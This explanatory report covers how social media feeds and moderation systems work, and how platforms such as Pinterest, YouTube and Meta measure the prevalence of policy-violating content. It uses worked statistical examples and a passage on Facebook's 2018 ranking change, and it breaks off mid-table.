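# Safety assurance for content recommendation and content moderation systems

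## How feeds and moderation systems work, and what safety assurance means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do with it. Content moderation means finding content that breaks the law or a platform's rules and removing it, labelling it or reducing its reach. Social networks and video apps run both on nearly everything their users post. Safety assurance here means producing evidence, in a form others can examine, that the two together keep harm to people within acceptable limits.

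Software does most of this work because of the volume of content. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cites an estimate that users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. To watch all of it once, 30,000 people would have to be watching at any given time, day and night.

### Checking a new post

Suppose someone uploads a short video about a strict diet. Software first computes the file's digital fingerprint (a "hash") and compares it with the fingerprints of material that people have already identified as illegal, such as images of child sexual abuse. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared database of terrorist and violent extremist material, which companies maintain through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Matching is fast and makes few mistakes, but it finds only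 copies of material that people have already identified.

The diet video is new, so it goes on to classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as hate speech. Some classifiers are small models trained on posts labeled by human reviewers. Others are large language models that take a policy's text and a post as input and return a category or a score. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for a service of this kind, with classifiers for spam, post category and policy violations.

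To turn scores into actions, the platform sets a cut-off, called the decision threshold, and acts on items that score above it. Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, and recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 out of a million posts violate a policy.

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Truly violating | Precision | Recall | Violations missed | Innocent posts flagged |
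|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 720 | 90% | 72% | 280 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 950 | 32% | 95% | 50 | 2,050 |

Lowering the threshold can only add posts to the flagged set, so recall rises or stays level. The added posts have lower scores and a larger share of them are innocent, so precision usually falls. In the example, the platform catches 230 more violations and wrongly flags 1,970 more posts. While the scores of violating and innocent posts overlap, no threshold eliminates both missed violations and wrongful flags. The platform needs a better classifier to do that. Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to look for violations among the posts that the classifier did not flag.

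The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged post. Removal is the most severe of several options. In a summary on a Singapore government website, TikTok says it removes what its rules forbid, restricts some videos to adults, adds labels or warning screens, and makes some videos ineligible for the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos. An ineligible video stays on its creator's profile, but the recommender system does not offer it to anyone.

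This last option combines moderation and recommendation. A moderator or classifier judges the post, and that judgement limits what the recommender system may select. Much of this material is "borderline content", which Howard, Neudert, Gallacher and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, define as harmful content that falls just short of breaking the law or the service's rules. If the judgement is wrong, the creator loses audience but the post stays up, so a platform can accept lower precision than it would for removal.

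### Choosing and ordering the feed

If the diet video passes, the recommender system doesn't yet have any data on how users react to it. According to Meßmer and Degeling, TikTok's system first shows a new video to a small number of users, then uses their reactions to decide who else should see it. If the video does well, the system shows it to larger and larger groups.

X's code documents the later steps in more detail. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers candidate posts from two sources. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a search across the whole platform, in which a model represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

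A larger model scores what remains. For each post it estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, linger over it, report it, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Social Media Today gives the same values for replies and copied links. The following comparison of two posts uses these weights with invented probabilities.

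| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Contribution | Probability, post B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.167** | | **0.193** |

Post B ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, even though they are less than half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. The formula does not account for whether the reply is angry. The weights therefore have a large effect on what kinds of posts rank highly, as does the choice of which actions to predict. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of the code Twitter released in 2023, said it was good that the code did not appear to predict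 lingering, because such predictions promote trashy posts that people stare at but would never share. The 2026 code does predict lingering.

Re-ranking rules then adjust the scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and later ones keep less, to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent. Another step spaces out similar posts.

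Moderation happens again after ranking, when X runs a final visibility filter to remove deleted posts, spam, gore and similar content. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* in August 2026 that the published code covers such filters as well as the ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the filter applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the user does not follow. One is a spam classifier with a threshold set for high recall, which means more false alarms. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and nobody else. Wrongly hiding a stranger's post does the user little harm, whereas the same mistake with a followed account would hide something the user had chosen to receive.

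When the user reacts or scrolls past, the platform records it. It uses these records to make its next predictions and, from time to time, to retrain the model. The difficulty, Knott and colleagues point out, is that the system learns from behaviour that its own earlier choices helped to produce. If someone watches three diet videos because the feed offered three, the records look much like those of a person who went looking for them. In theoretical models, this dependence can move users toward arbitrary pockets of content. How often this happens on real platforms is disputed. Knott and colleagues found that outside studies gave very mixed results, partly because researchers without access to a platform cannot run experiments on its ranking.

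### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. Harm is the injury or loss itself, such as a young man in a personal crisis injuring himself. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In this example, the hazard could be that his feed has filled up with videos about self-harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If a classifier that removes self-harm videos has a recall of 90 per cent, it misses one violating video in ten, and the residual risk includes the harm those videos could do to people who see them.

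A hazard analysis is a systematic search, before harm occurs, for the ways a system can reach a hazardous state. Meßmer and Degeling propose something close to this for feeds. Auditors would break a vague risk, such as damage to "mental well-being", into scenarios that each specify an affected person, a harm, the parts of the platform involved and the wider impact. Their example is a young adult in crisis whose timeline shows too much self-harm content. They call the excessive exposure the harm, but in engineering terms it is the hazard, and the harm is the injury that may follow. The distinction matters because a platform can count exposures in its own records but seldom learns what happened to the viewer afterwards.

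Harm from a feed is harder to identify than an aircraft crash, because a feed can do damage even when every item in it is permitted. When TikTok revised its rules in 2024, it singled out topics such as dieting, extreme fitness and sadness. Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page by cracking down “problematic* (2024) reported that videos on these topics would no longer qualify for the feed. BTW Media's *TikTok updates its eligibility standards* described a milder rule, under which such videos are acceptable occasionally but a problem in clusters, so TikTok interrupts repetitive runs of them. The two rules require different tests, because an inspector can check a ban one video at a time but can only check a limit on clusters by examining the sequence of videos that one person sees.

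The harm may also fall on very few people. If a million users all watch the same number of videos, and self-harm content makes up half the feed for 1,000 of them and none of it for the rest, that content accounts for only 0.05 per cent of all views. An average such as prevalence, the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy, would look reassuring even though 1,000 people were in serious trouble. If the policy permitted the videos, prevalence would not count them at all. The people affected are not a random sample of users either. Howard and colleagues note that some researchers argue "rabbit holes", in which a system recommends ever more extreme content, occur more often among users already inclined to seek it out.

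Removing more content also carries risks, since every false alarm silences someone, and a classifier for eating-disorder content may well catch people describing their recovery. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) treat free expression and safety as values in tension, and they also describe a conflict within a single user. They leave open whether a platform should refuse a woman the dieting videos she has asked for if it can infer that she has an eating disorder and research suggests that such videos make people with eating disorders worse. Knott and colleagues would give the communities most harmed by content the most say in defining what counts as harmful, and they expect definitions to differ between countries. A global platform with one threshold per policy would find it hard to accommodate those differences.

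### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what people need in real use. Suppose a platform specifies that no run of twenty videos may contain more than two about dieting. To verify the rule, engineers replay a large number of feeds and count. Even if every feed passes, the rule may not help the people it was meant to protect. Someone who watches 200 videos a day can see twenty about dieting without any breach, and the count leaves out any diet video that the classifier has labeled as cooking. To validate the rule, the platform would have to find out whether vulnerable users see less of this material and are better off for it.

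Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property. It draws on evidence from both kinds of check, and others must be able to examine that evidence. A platform's private conviction that its feed is safe is not assurance, even if it is correct. In some industries, companies set out the whole argument and its evidence in a document called a safety case.

In a study for the British regulator Ofcom, Howard and colleagues sort the available evidence about feeds by method. A platform can observe what users see, for instance by counting views of violating content, ask users through surveys or diaries, or run experiments. The experiments are usually A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed version of the product and compare them with the rest. Experiments can show that a design choice caused a change in exposure, while observation and surveys mostly describe what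 users encounter, though comparing results before and after a redesign gives some indication of cause.

Published code is also evidence, though limited. An outsider can use X's code to verify that the ranking formula has the form the company describes. The May 2026 release also includes a miniature version of the ranking model, so anyone can run the pipeline. But an outsider cannot learn from either one how much self-harm content the full model shows a particular nineteen-year-old.

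### What European and British law require

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts the heaviest duties on very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 34 requires them to assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists four types of risk: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression; effects on elections, civic debate and public security; and effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender and moderation systems contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and lists testing and adapting recommender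 systems as one option.

Under Article 37, the platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the platform has complied with its duties under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not simply positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. In February 2023, Meßmer and Degeling warned that, without guidance on method, such audits could turn into "audit-washing", with platforms using them to legitimise what they already do. The European Commission adopted rules for the audits that October. Even a positive opinion does not establish that a feed is safe, because a platform can assess a risk diligently and take reasonable measures while much of the risk remains.

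Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, enforced by Ofcom, covers services of all sizes on which users can encounter each other's content. Providers must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, taking their algorithms into account, and must take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. They must assess the risk again before significantly changing the service's design. Services that children are likely to use have further duties concerning material that is legal but harmful to children, including content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Providers must also have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. Unlike the DSA, the Act does not require a yearly independent audit, but Ofcom can decide case by case to demand information from a provider or require a report by an outside expert.

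## How Pinterest measures the harmful content its users see

To assess the risk that users will encounter harmful content, a platform first has to know how much of it they already see. The accuracy of its classifiers is not enough to determine this. Suppose again that 1,000 of 1,000,000 items violate a policy, and that a classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent items (its false-positive rate). It catches 900 violations but also flags 9,990 innocent items, because innocent items far outnumber violations. Only about 8 per cent of the items it flags are violations (its precision), yet it classifies about 99 per cent of all items correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.9 per cent.

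Even a correct count of violating items would not measure exposure. The 100 violations that the classifier missed may have had no viewers or millions. Removal counts have the same weakness, because they include items that few people saw. YouTube (2021), for example, reported that it took down 75 per cent of violating videos before they reached ten views. User reports are also a poor guide, because many people never report what they see, and those who seek out banned material have little reason to report it.

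Pinterest, a site where people save and share images and videos as "Pins", estimates exposure directly. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run every day for over a year. It estimates a separate prevalence for each policy:

prevalence = Σ (C × Y) / Σ C

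Here C is the number of views an item received that day, and Y is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 otherwise. A violating Pin with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as one with a single view. Across policies, the estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

### Sampling from the day's views

Pinterest users view tens of millions of different items a day, far too many to label, so the system takes a sample. A purely random sample would contain very few violations. The system therefore raises the chance of selecting items that many people saw and items that Pinterest's existing safety classifiers consider risky. In the usual configuration, each item's weight is

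w = C × (s + ε)

where s is the classifier's risk score and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. New items without a score receive a substitute, such as the day's median. An item's probability of selection on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

The software draws the sample in a single pass through the logs. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, so items with larger weights are more likely to be selected. A language model then labels each selected item. It receives the images or video frames, the title and other text, and a description of the policy that Pinterest's experts have reviewed, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence rating. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement and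 does not remove content based on them.

The sample now contains far too many risky items. To correct for this, the estimator divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Both sums run over the sampled items. For example, suppose a small platform has 1,000 items and 10,000 views, and the sample consists of 20 independent draws. This example ignores ε.

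| | Low-risk items | High-risk items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 900 | 100 |
| Views per item | 10 | 10 |
| Risk score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight per item | 1 | 9 |
| Probability per draw, p | 1/1,800 | 1/200 |
| Items drawn | 10 | 10 |
| Labeled as violating | 0 | 4 |
| C / p for each item drawn | 18,000 | 2,000 |

Four of the 20 sampled items, or 20 per cent, violate the policy. After reweighting, the top sum is 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 and the bottom sum is 10 × 18,000 + 10 × 2,000 = 200,000, so the estimate is 4 per cent. This is correct for these labels, because high-risk items account for a tenth of the views and 40 per cent of the sampled high-risk items violate the policy. A sample of 20 weighted by views alone would have contained only about two high-risk items, and quite possibly no violations.

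The system also reports a 95 per cent confidence interval, which expresses how far the luck of the draw could have moved the estimate. For each sampled item it computes a residual, e = (C × Y − estimate × C) / p. With m draws, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ (e − mean of e)² / (m × (m − 1) × X²)

where X is the average of C / p, an estimate of total views. The interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. In the example that is 4 per cent plus or minus 4.5 points, which is useless. On a larger platform with the same mix of content, 2,000 draws would narrow the interval to between about 3.6 and 4.4 per cent.

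The main advantage of this design is that the risk scores can be wrong without biasing the result. If a platform measured prevalence with the same classifier it uses for enforcement, it would miss whatever that classifier misses. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Pinterest, calls this "grading our own homework". Under the sampling design, a violation with a low score still has some chance of selection, and it is weighted heavily if selected. But this weighting makes the estimate volatile. If one of the ten low-risk items in the example had been a violation, the estimate would have jumped from 4 to 13 per cent.

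Dobi and colleagues tested both properties on a synthetic population of 300,000 items. When they made the risk scores much less informative, the estimate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 63 per cent. Weighting by risk score as well as views narrowed the interval by about 46 per cent compared with weighting by views alone. Relying too strongly on the score made the estimate less precise. When they raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few items with very large correction factors dominated the result.

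In production, sampling with the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Daily samples range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels per policy, enough to detect a relative change of 5 to 6.5 per cent from one week to the next. Pinterest estimates that 1,000 labels cost about 95 per cent less than they would with human review. Results arrive within a day, whereas human labeling took days to weeks and limited the company to monthly or quarterly studies. A policy prompt takes about 3,000 tokens (the units of text or image data that a model processes) and each image about 400, so labeling 50,000 single-image items a day takes roughly 170 million input tokens.

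Anyone can rerun the published simulation to confirm that the estimator works, but Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders don't know how much violating content its users see.

### Checking the labels

Every estimate depends on the language model's labels, which Pinterest checks against a reference set labeled by its own policy experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Golden Set. Pinterest also uses it to score human reviewers and to compare the cost and quality of different models and prompts. Before launching a prevalence metric, Pinterest compares the model's result with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and the difference has to fall within a limit set for that policy. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically repeats the expert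 comparison because models, policies and content change.

Dobi and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their conclusion that the automated system performs "on par with human review". They compared several labelers with a single trained reviewer who was not a policy expert, and treated policy experts' labels as correct. The differences below are in percentage points. Higher recall and a lower false-positive rate are better.

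| Labeler | Policy A: recall | Policy A: false positives | Policy B: recall | Policy B: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three language-model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

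The three-call majority performs similarly to one human reviewer on policy B. On policy A, it misses five more of every hundred violations but raises fewer false alarms. Matching a single reviewer is a modest standard, since a vote among three humans beats one reviewer on every measure, and reviewers often disagree with one another. The experts' labels are not entirely fixed either, as the experts had already rechecked their reference set for policy A once before this comparison.

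A good average on a reference set can also hide a consistent mistake. Functional tests look for such mistakes with short test cases, each built around one kind of expression. The best-known suite for hate speech, HateCheck, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2021, has 3,728 cases covering 29 kinds of expression. Some are hateful sentences with disguised spelling. Others only resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it, or a slur that members of the targeted group use about themselves. The classifiers they tested, including the widely used Perspective, wrongly flagged many of these harmless cases. A classifier with this fault silences people who are answering abuse when it is used for enforcement, and counts their replies as hate speech when it is used to estimate prevalence. Because the test sentences are artificial, a failure rate on HateCheck does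 not show how often the mistake occurs in real posts.

Classifiers also tend to perform worse in languages for which developers have little labeled text. In 2022 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility published a review, commissioned by Meta, of the company's moderation during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which has far fewer speakers. The reviewers found that Meta enforced its rules too much against Arabic content and too little against Hebrew content, so having a classifier did not guarantee fair treatment. Röttger and colleagues have since extended HateCheck to ten languages besides English, which still leaves out most of the languages used on global platforms.

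### When violations are rarer than labeling mistakes

Even a very accurate labeler can give a badly wrong prevalence figure. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1 per cent. The labeler has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which is another name for recall, and a specificity of 99.5 per cent, meaning that it correctly clears 99.5 per cent of innocent items. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violating and the labeler finds 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 999,000, or 4,995. The reported prevalence is 0.59 per cent, nearly six times the true figure. In general,

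reported prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. For rare violations, f matters much more than r. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the figure by a tenth, whereas false alarms can multiply it. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

The same errors make real improvements look smaller. If the platform in the example halved its true prevalence to 0.05 per cent, the reported figure would fall only from 0.59 to 0.54 per cent. The errors can also distort comparisons between countries. If two countries both had a true prevalence of 0.1 per cent, but the labeler's false-positive rate was 0.05 per cent in one country's language and 0.5 per cent in the other's, the reported figures would be 0.14 and 0.59 per cent.

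Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction, which solves the equation above for θ:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (0.9 − 0.005) gives the true prevalence, 0.1 per cent. But the formula needs a very precise value of f. If the platform estimated f at 0.4 per cent, the corrected prevalence would be 0.21 per cent, about twice the true value. If it estimated f at 0.6 per cent, the result would be negative. Checking 10,000 randomly chosen innocent views would give an estimate for f of 0.5 per cent plus or minus about 0.14 percentage points, a margin larger than the prevalence itself.

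Error rates also vary between items, and widely seen or risky items may be harder to judge. So Pinterest estimates r and f on items drawn the same way as the main sample, and weights each item by its views. A reference set full of difficult cases would give the wrong values for r and f.

In daily use, Pinterest reports the uncorrected figure, and applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. For a policy with a measured prevalence of 0.1 per cent, the first threshold is an f of one wrong label in 10,000 innocent views. To be 95 per cent confident that f is below that, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 innocent views and find no mistakes. For the rarest policies, the trend in measured prevalence is therefore probably more trustworthy than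 its level, provided the labeler's behaviour stays constant.

Dobi and colleagues add that most of their false positives are close to the policy line, so even an inflated estimate reflects unpleasant content that users saw. They treat sudden rises as suspect until experts have examined the items that most influenced the estimate. This is sensible given the mathematics, but a team that rechecks rises more strictly than falls will tend to correct only its overestimates.

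### What YouTube and Meta publish

YouTube and Meta do publish their rates. YouTube's measure, the violative view rate, is the percentage of views that went to videos violating any of its Community Guidelines except those on spam. YouTube estimates it from a sample labeled by human reviewers. Google commissioned and paid for a review of the statistics by Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

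Barnett (2021) reports in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* that YouTube divides views into five groups, four by classifier score and one for videos without a score. It samples the riskier groups more heavily and adjusts the sample sizes daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett tested the design on an invented population with a true rate of 0.2 per cent. With 4,000 sampled views a day, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. Using nine groups reduced it only to 0.052, so he saw no need for more groups. Averaging over the 91 days of a quarter reduces daily errors of that size to a margin of about 0.01 points, which matches the margin YouTube reported.

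Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". His review supports the sampling design but is weaker evidence for the rate. He had no access to YouTube's data or code and did not evaluate the quality of the human reviews, and the margin of error of 0.01 percentage points covers only sampling error. The reported rate for early 2021 was 0.18 per cent. If reviewers had 90 per cent recall and wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent views, the true rate would have been about 0.09 per cent, far outside the margin. Barnett's conclusion also misstates the rate as about 0.01 per cent, although his table gives 0.18 per cent.

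Meta publishes a separate rate for each type of violation. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), the company samples more heavily from parts of its services where violations are more common, and may have two people label an item, with a third to break ties. It reports a 95 per cent range, or only an upper limit when violations are too rare for a precise estimate. The measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 per cent of views and leaves out private messages. Meta samples content in several languages but enforces its rules in many more.

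The table combines YouTube's launch announcement, a figure for 2017 that the NZ Herald reported, and the latest rates in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all rules except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.16–0.18% (Q4 2020) | Investment in staff and machine learning |
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
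| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |

These rates can't be used to rank the platforms because YouTube reports one rate for nearly all its rules, Meta reports a separate rate for each policy, and each company uses its own definitions.

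Meta's reports also show how much a measured rate can depend on who labels the sample and how. In August 2025, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram had risen because of better measurement, with "no actual increase in views". Several rates rose on both services the next quarter, and *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for a rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. The published ranges were one or two hundredths of a percentage point wide, and the rise was about three or four hundredths.

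In that last report, from March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI tools to measure prevalence for its next figures. In the overview of the following report, Meta credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook but does not mention any change in measurement. Without figures from both methods for the same period, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from changes in the feed and how much from changes in labeling.

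### Bringing prevalence into experiments

To learn whether a new ranking rule reduces users' exposure to harmful content, a platform has to measure prevalence in both groups of an A/B test. Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, and a bulk labeling job takes 10 to 24 hours, so labeling a new sample for every group is impractical. Xu and colleagues instead use a surrogate for the labels, the risk score that a classifier has already given each item.

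They first divide the scores into ranges and use one large labeled sample to estimate what share of views in each range belongs to the target category. For each experiment, they then count how the views in each group are distributed across the ranges:

estimated prevalence = Σ (share of views in a score range × violating share in that range)

Here is an invented example of a test that filters out some high-scoring items. It uses three score ranges, where Pinterest used ten.

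| Score range | Violating share in range | Views in control group | Views in treatment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 to 1 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| **Estimated prevalence** | | **0.52%** | **0.34%** |

The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that the violating share within each range stays the same. A filter can break that assumption. In the example, low-scoring items replaced the filtered ones, and the calculation assumes that only 0.1 per cent of these replacements are violating. If the ranking system filled the gap with similar material that the classifier fails to recognise, the real share would be higher. In the extreme case, where the replacements violate as often as the items they replaced, exposure would not change, but the surrogate would still fall by about a third.

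Xu and colleagues compared the surrogate with direct labeling in real experiments, although they altered the published numbers for confidentiality. In an experiment that filtered two categories, direct labeling showed prevalence falling from 3.61 to 2.91 per cent for the first and from 1.32 to 1.01 per cent for the second. The surrogate showed falls from 3.81 to 2.78 per cent and from 1.36 to 0.87 per cent, which were in the right direction but overstated each reduction by about half. Xu and colleagues state that all the surrogate estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the direct ones, but 0.87 per cent is outside its interval of 0.91 to 1.11 per cent. In another experiment, which only changed the look of an icon, both methods correctly found no significant effect.

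The surrogate is more useful for small changes. In a third experiment, direct labeling gave 3.83 per cent in the control group and 3.67 per cent in the treatment group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The surrogate, calculated separately for each day, showed a consistent reduction throughout the experiment, averaging about 4 per cent, and the combined result was highly significant. Because this calculation holds the violating share in each score range fixed, it is strong evidence that the treatment group saw fewer high-scoring items, but weaker evidence that it saw fewer items in the category. The paper's example categories, such as recipes, gardening and AI-generated content, are not harmful in themselves, and a classifier may be less accurate on content from people who are trying to evade it.

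### What a prevalence figure leaves out

Prevalence counts only content that the platform's policy prohibits, so a policy change can alter it even when users see the same content as before. Google notes in its log of *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly raised the violative view rate. Likewise, a platform that permits more will report a lower rate, whether or not it changed the rules to achieve that.

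Meta announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech, and has since reported that prevalence is stable in most areas. However, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. Both findings can be true because the group counted comments, whereas Meta estimates views, and a comment can be hateful without breaking Meta's current rules.

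Some harms have no prevalence figure. In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) wrote that it could not provide figures for misinformation as it does for content that violates its standards. Instead, it offered numbers of fake accounts and covert influence networks, which are a poor measure of how many false claims people read.

Prevalence also doesn't measure the cumulative harm that TikTok's limit on clusters addresses, because the labeler judges each item separately. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) acknowledges that some videos, such as those that idealise certain body types, may seem innocuous in a single view but cause problems for teenagers who watch many of them. YouTube limits repeated recommendations of such videos. Prevalence also treats all views of content that violates a given policy as equally harmful, whether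 the viewer is an adult who is unaffected or a child in crisis.

Finally, a platform has to count people as well as views to detect heavy exposure among a few people, like the 1,000 users in the earlier self-harm example. Suppose a million users each view 100 items a day and prevalence is 0.1 per cent, which makes 100,000 violating views. If those views fall randomly across users, about 95,000 people see at least one and fewer than 200 see more than two. Prevalence is the same if they all go to 1 per cent of users, but then 10,000 people see ten each, a tenth of everything they view that day.

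Dobi and colleagues propose a further metric, user reach, which is the share of daily users who see at least one violating item. Reach alone would be even more misleading here, since it is 9.5 per cent in the first case and only 1 per cent in the second. A platform would do better to count the people who see, say, five or more violating items in a day, which is practically nobody in the first case and 10,000 people in the second. Pinterest can use its daily sample to break exposure down by country, by the age of the content and by part of the app, but not to count these people, because the sampling uses total views per item and no user identities. This limits the personal data involved, but it also means Pinterest cannot tell from the sample whether ten people each saw one violating Pin or one person saw ten.

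## How Facebook tested its 2018 ranking change, and what the tests missed

An experiment that tracks only prevalence can miss harm from posts that a platform's rules allow. Facebook's researchers found a good deal of this harm after the company changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed in January 2018. Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

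### A score for "meaningful" interaction

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before, and wrote fewer posts of their own. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company feared people might eventually stop using the site. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts that start conversations. Publicly, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead justified the change by citing research that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected users to spend less time on the site.

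The new ranking aimed to increase a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Replying to an event invitation was worth 30 points according to Hagey and Horwitz, but 15 according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same group of documents. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

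The company had little more than a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. According to Metz, a researcher outside the company pointed out that the document describing this work did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. A five-word comment therefore earned the same points whether it was an insult or a message of condolence.

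The following example compares a video of an animal rescue with a list that mocks an ethnic group, both invented posts from public pages. The weights for Facebook's ranking before 2018 are also invented, because neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz gives the real ones.

| Expected actions per 1,000 viewers | Old weight | New weight | Animal rescue | Mocking list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 1 | 120 | 40 |
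| Reaction emojis | 1 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Reshares without text | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
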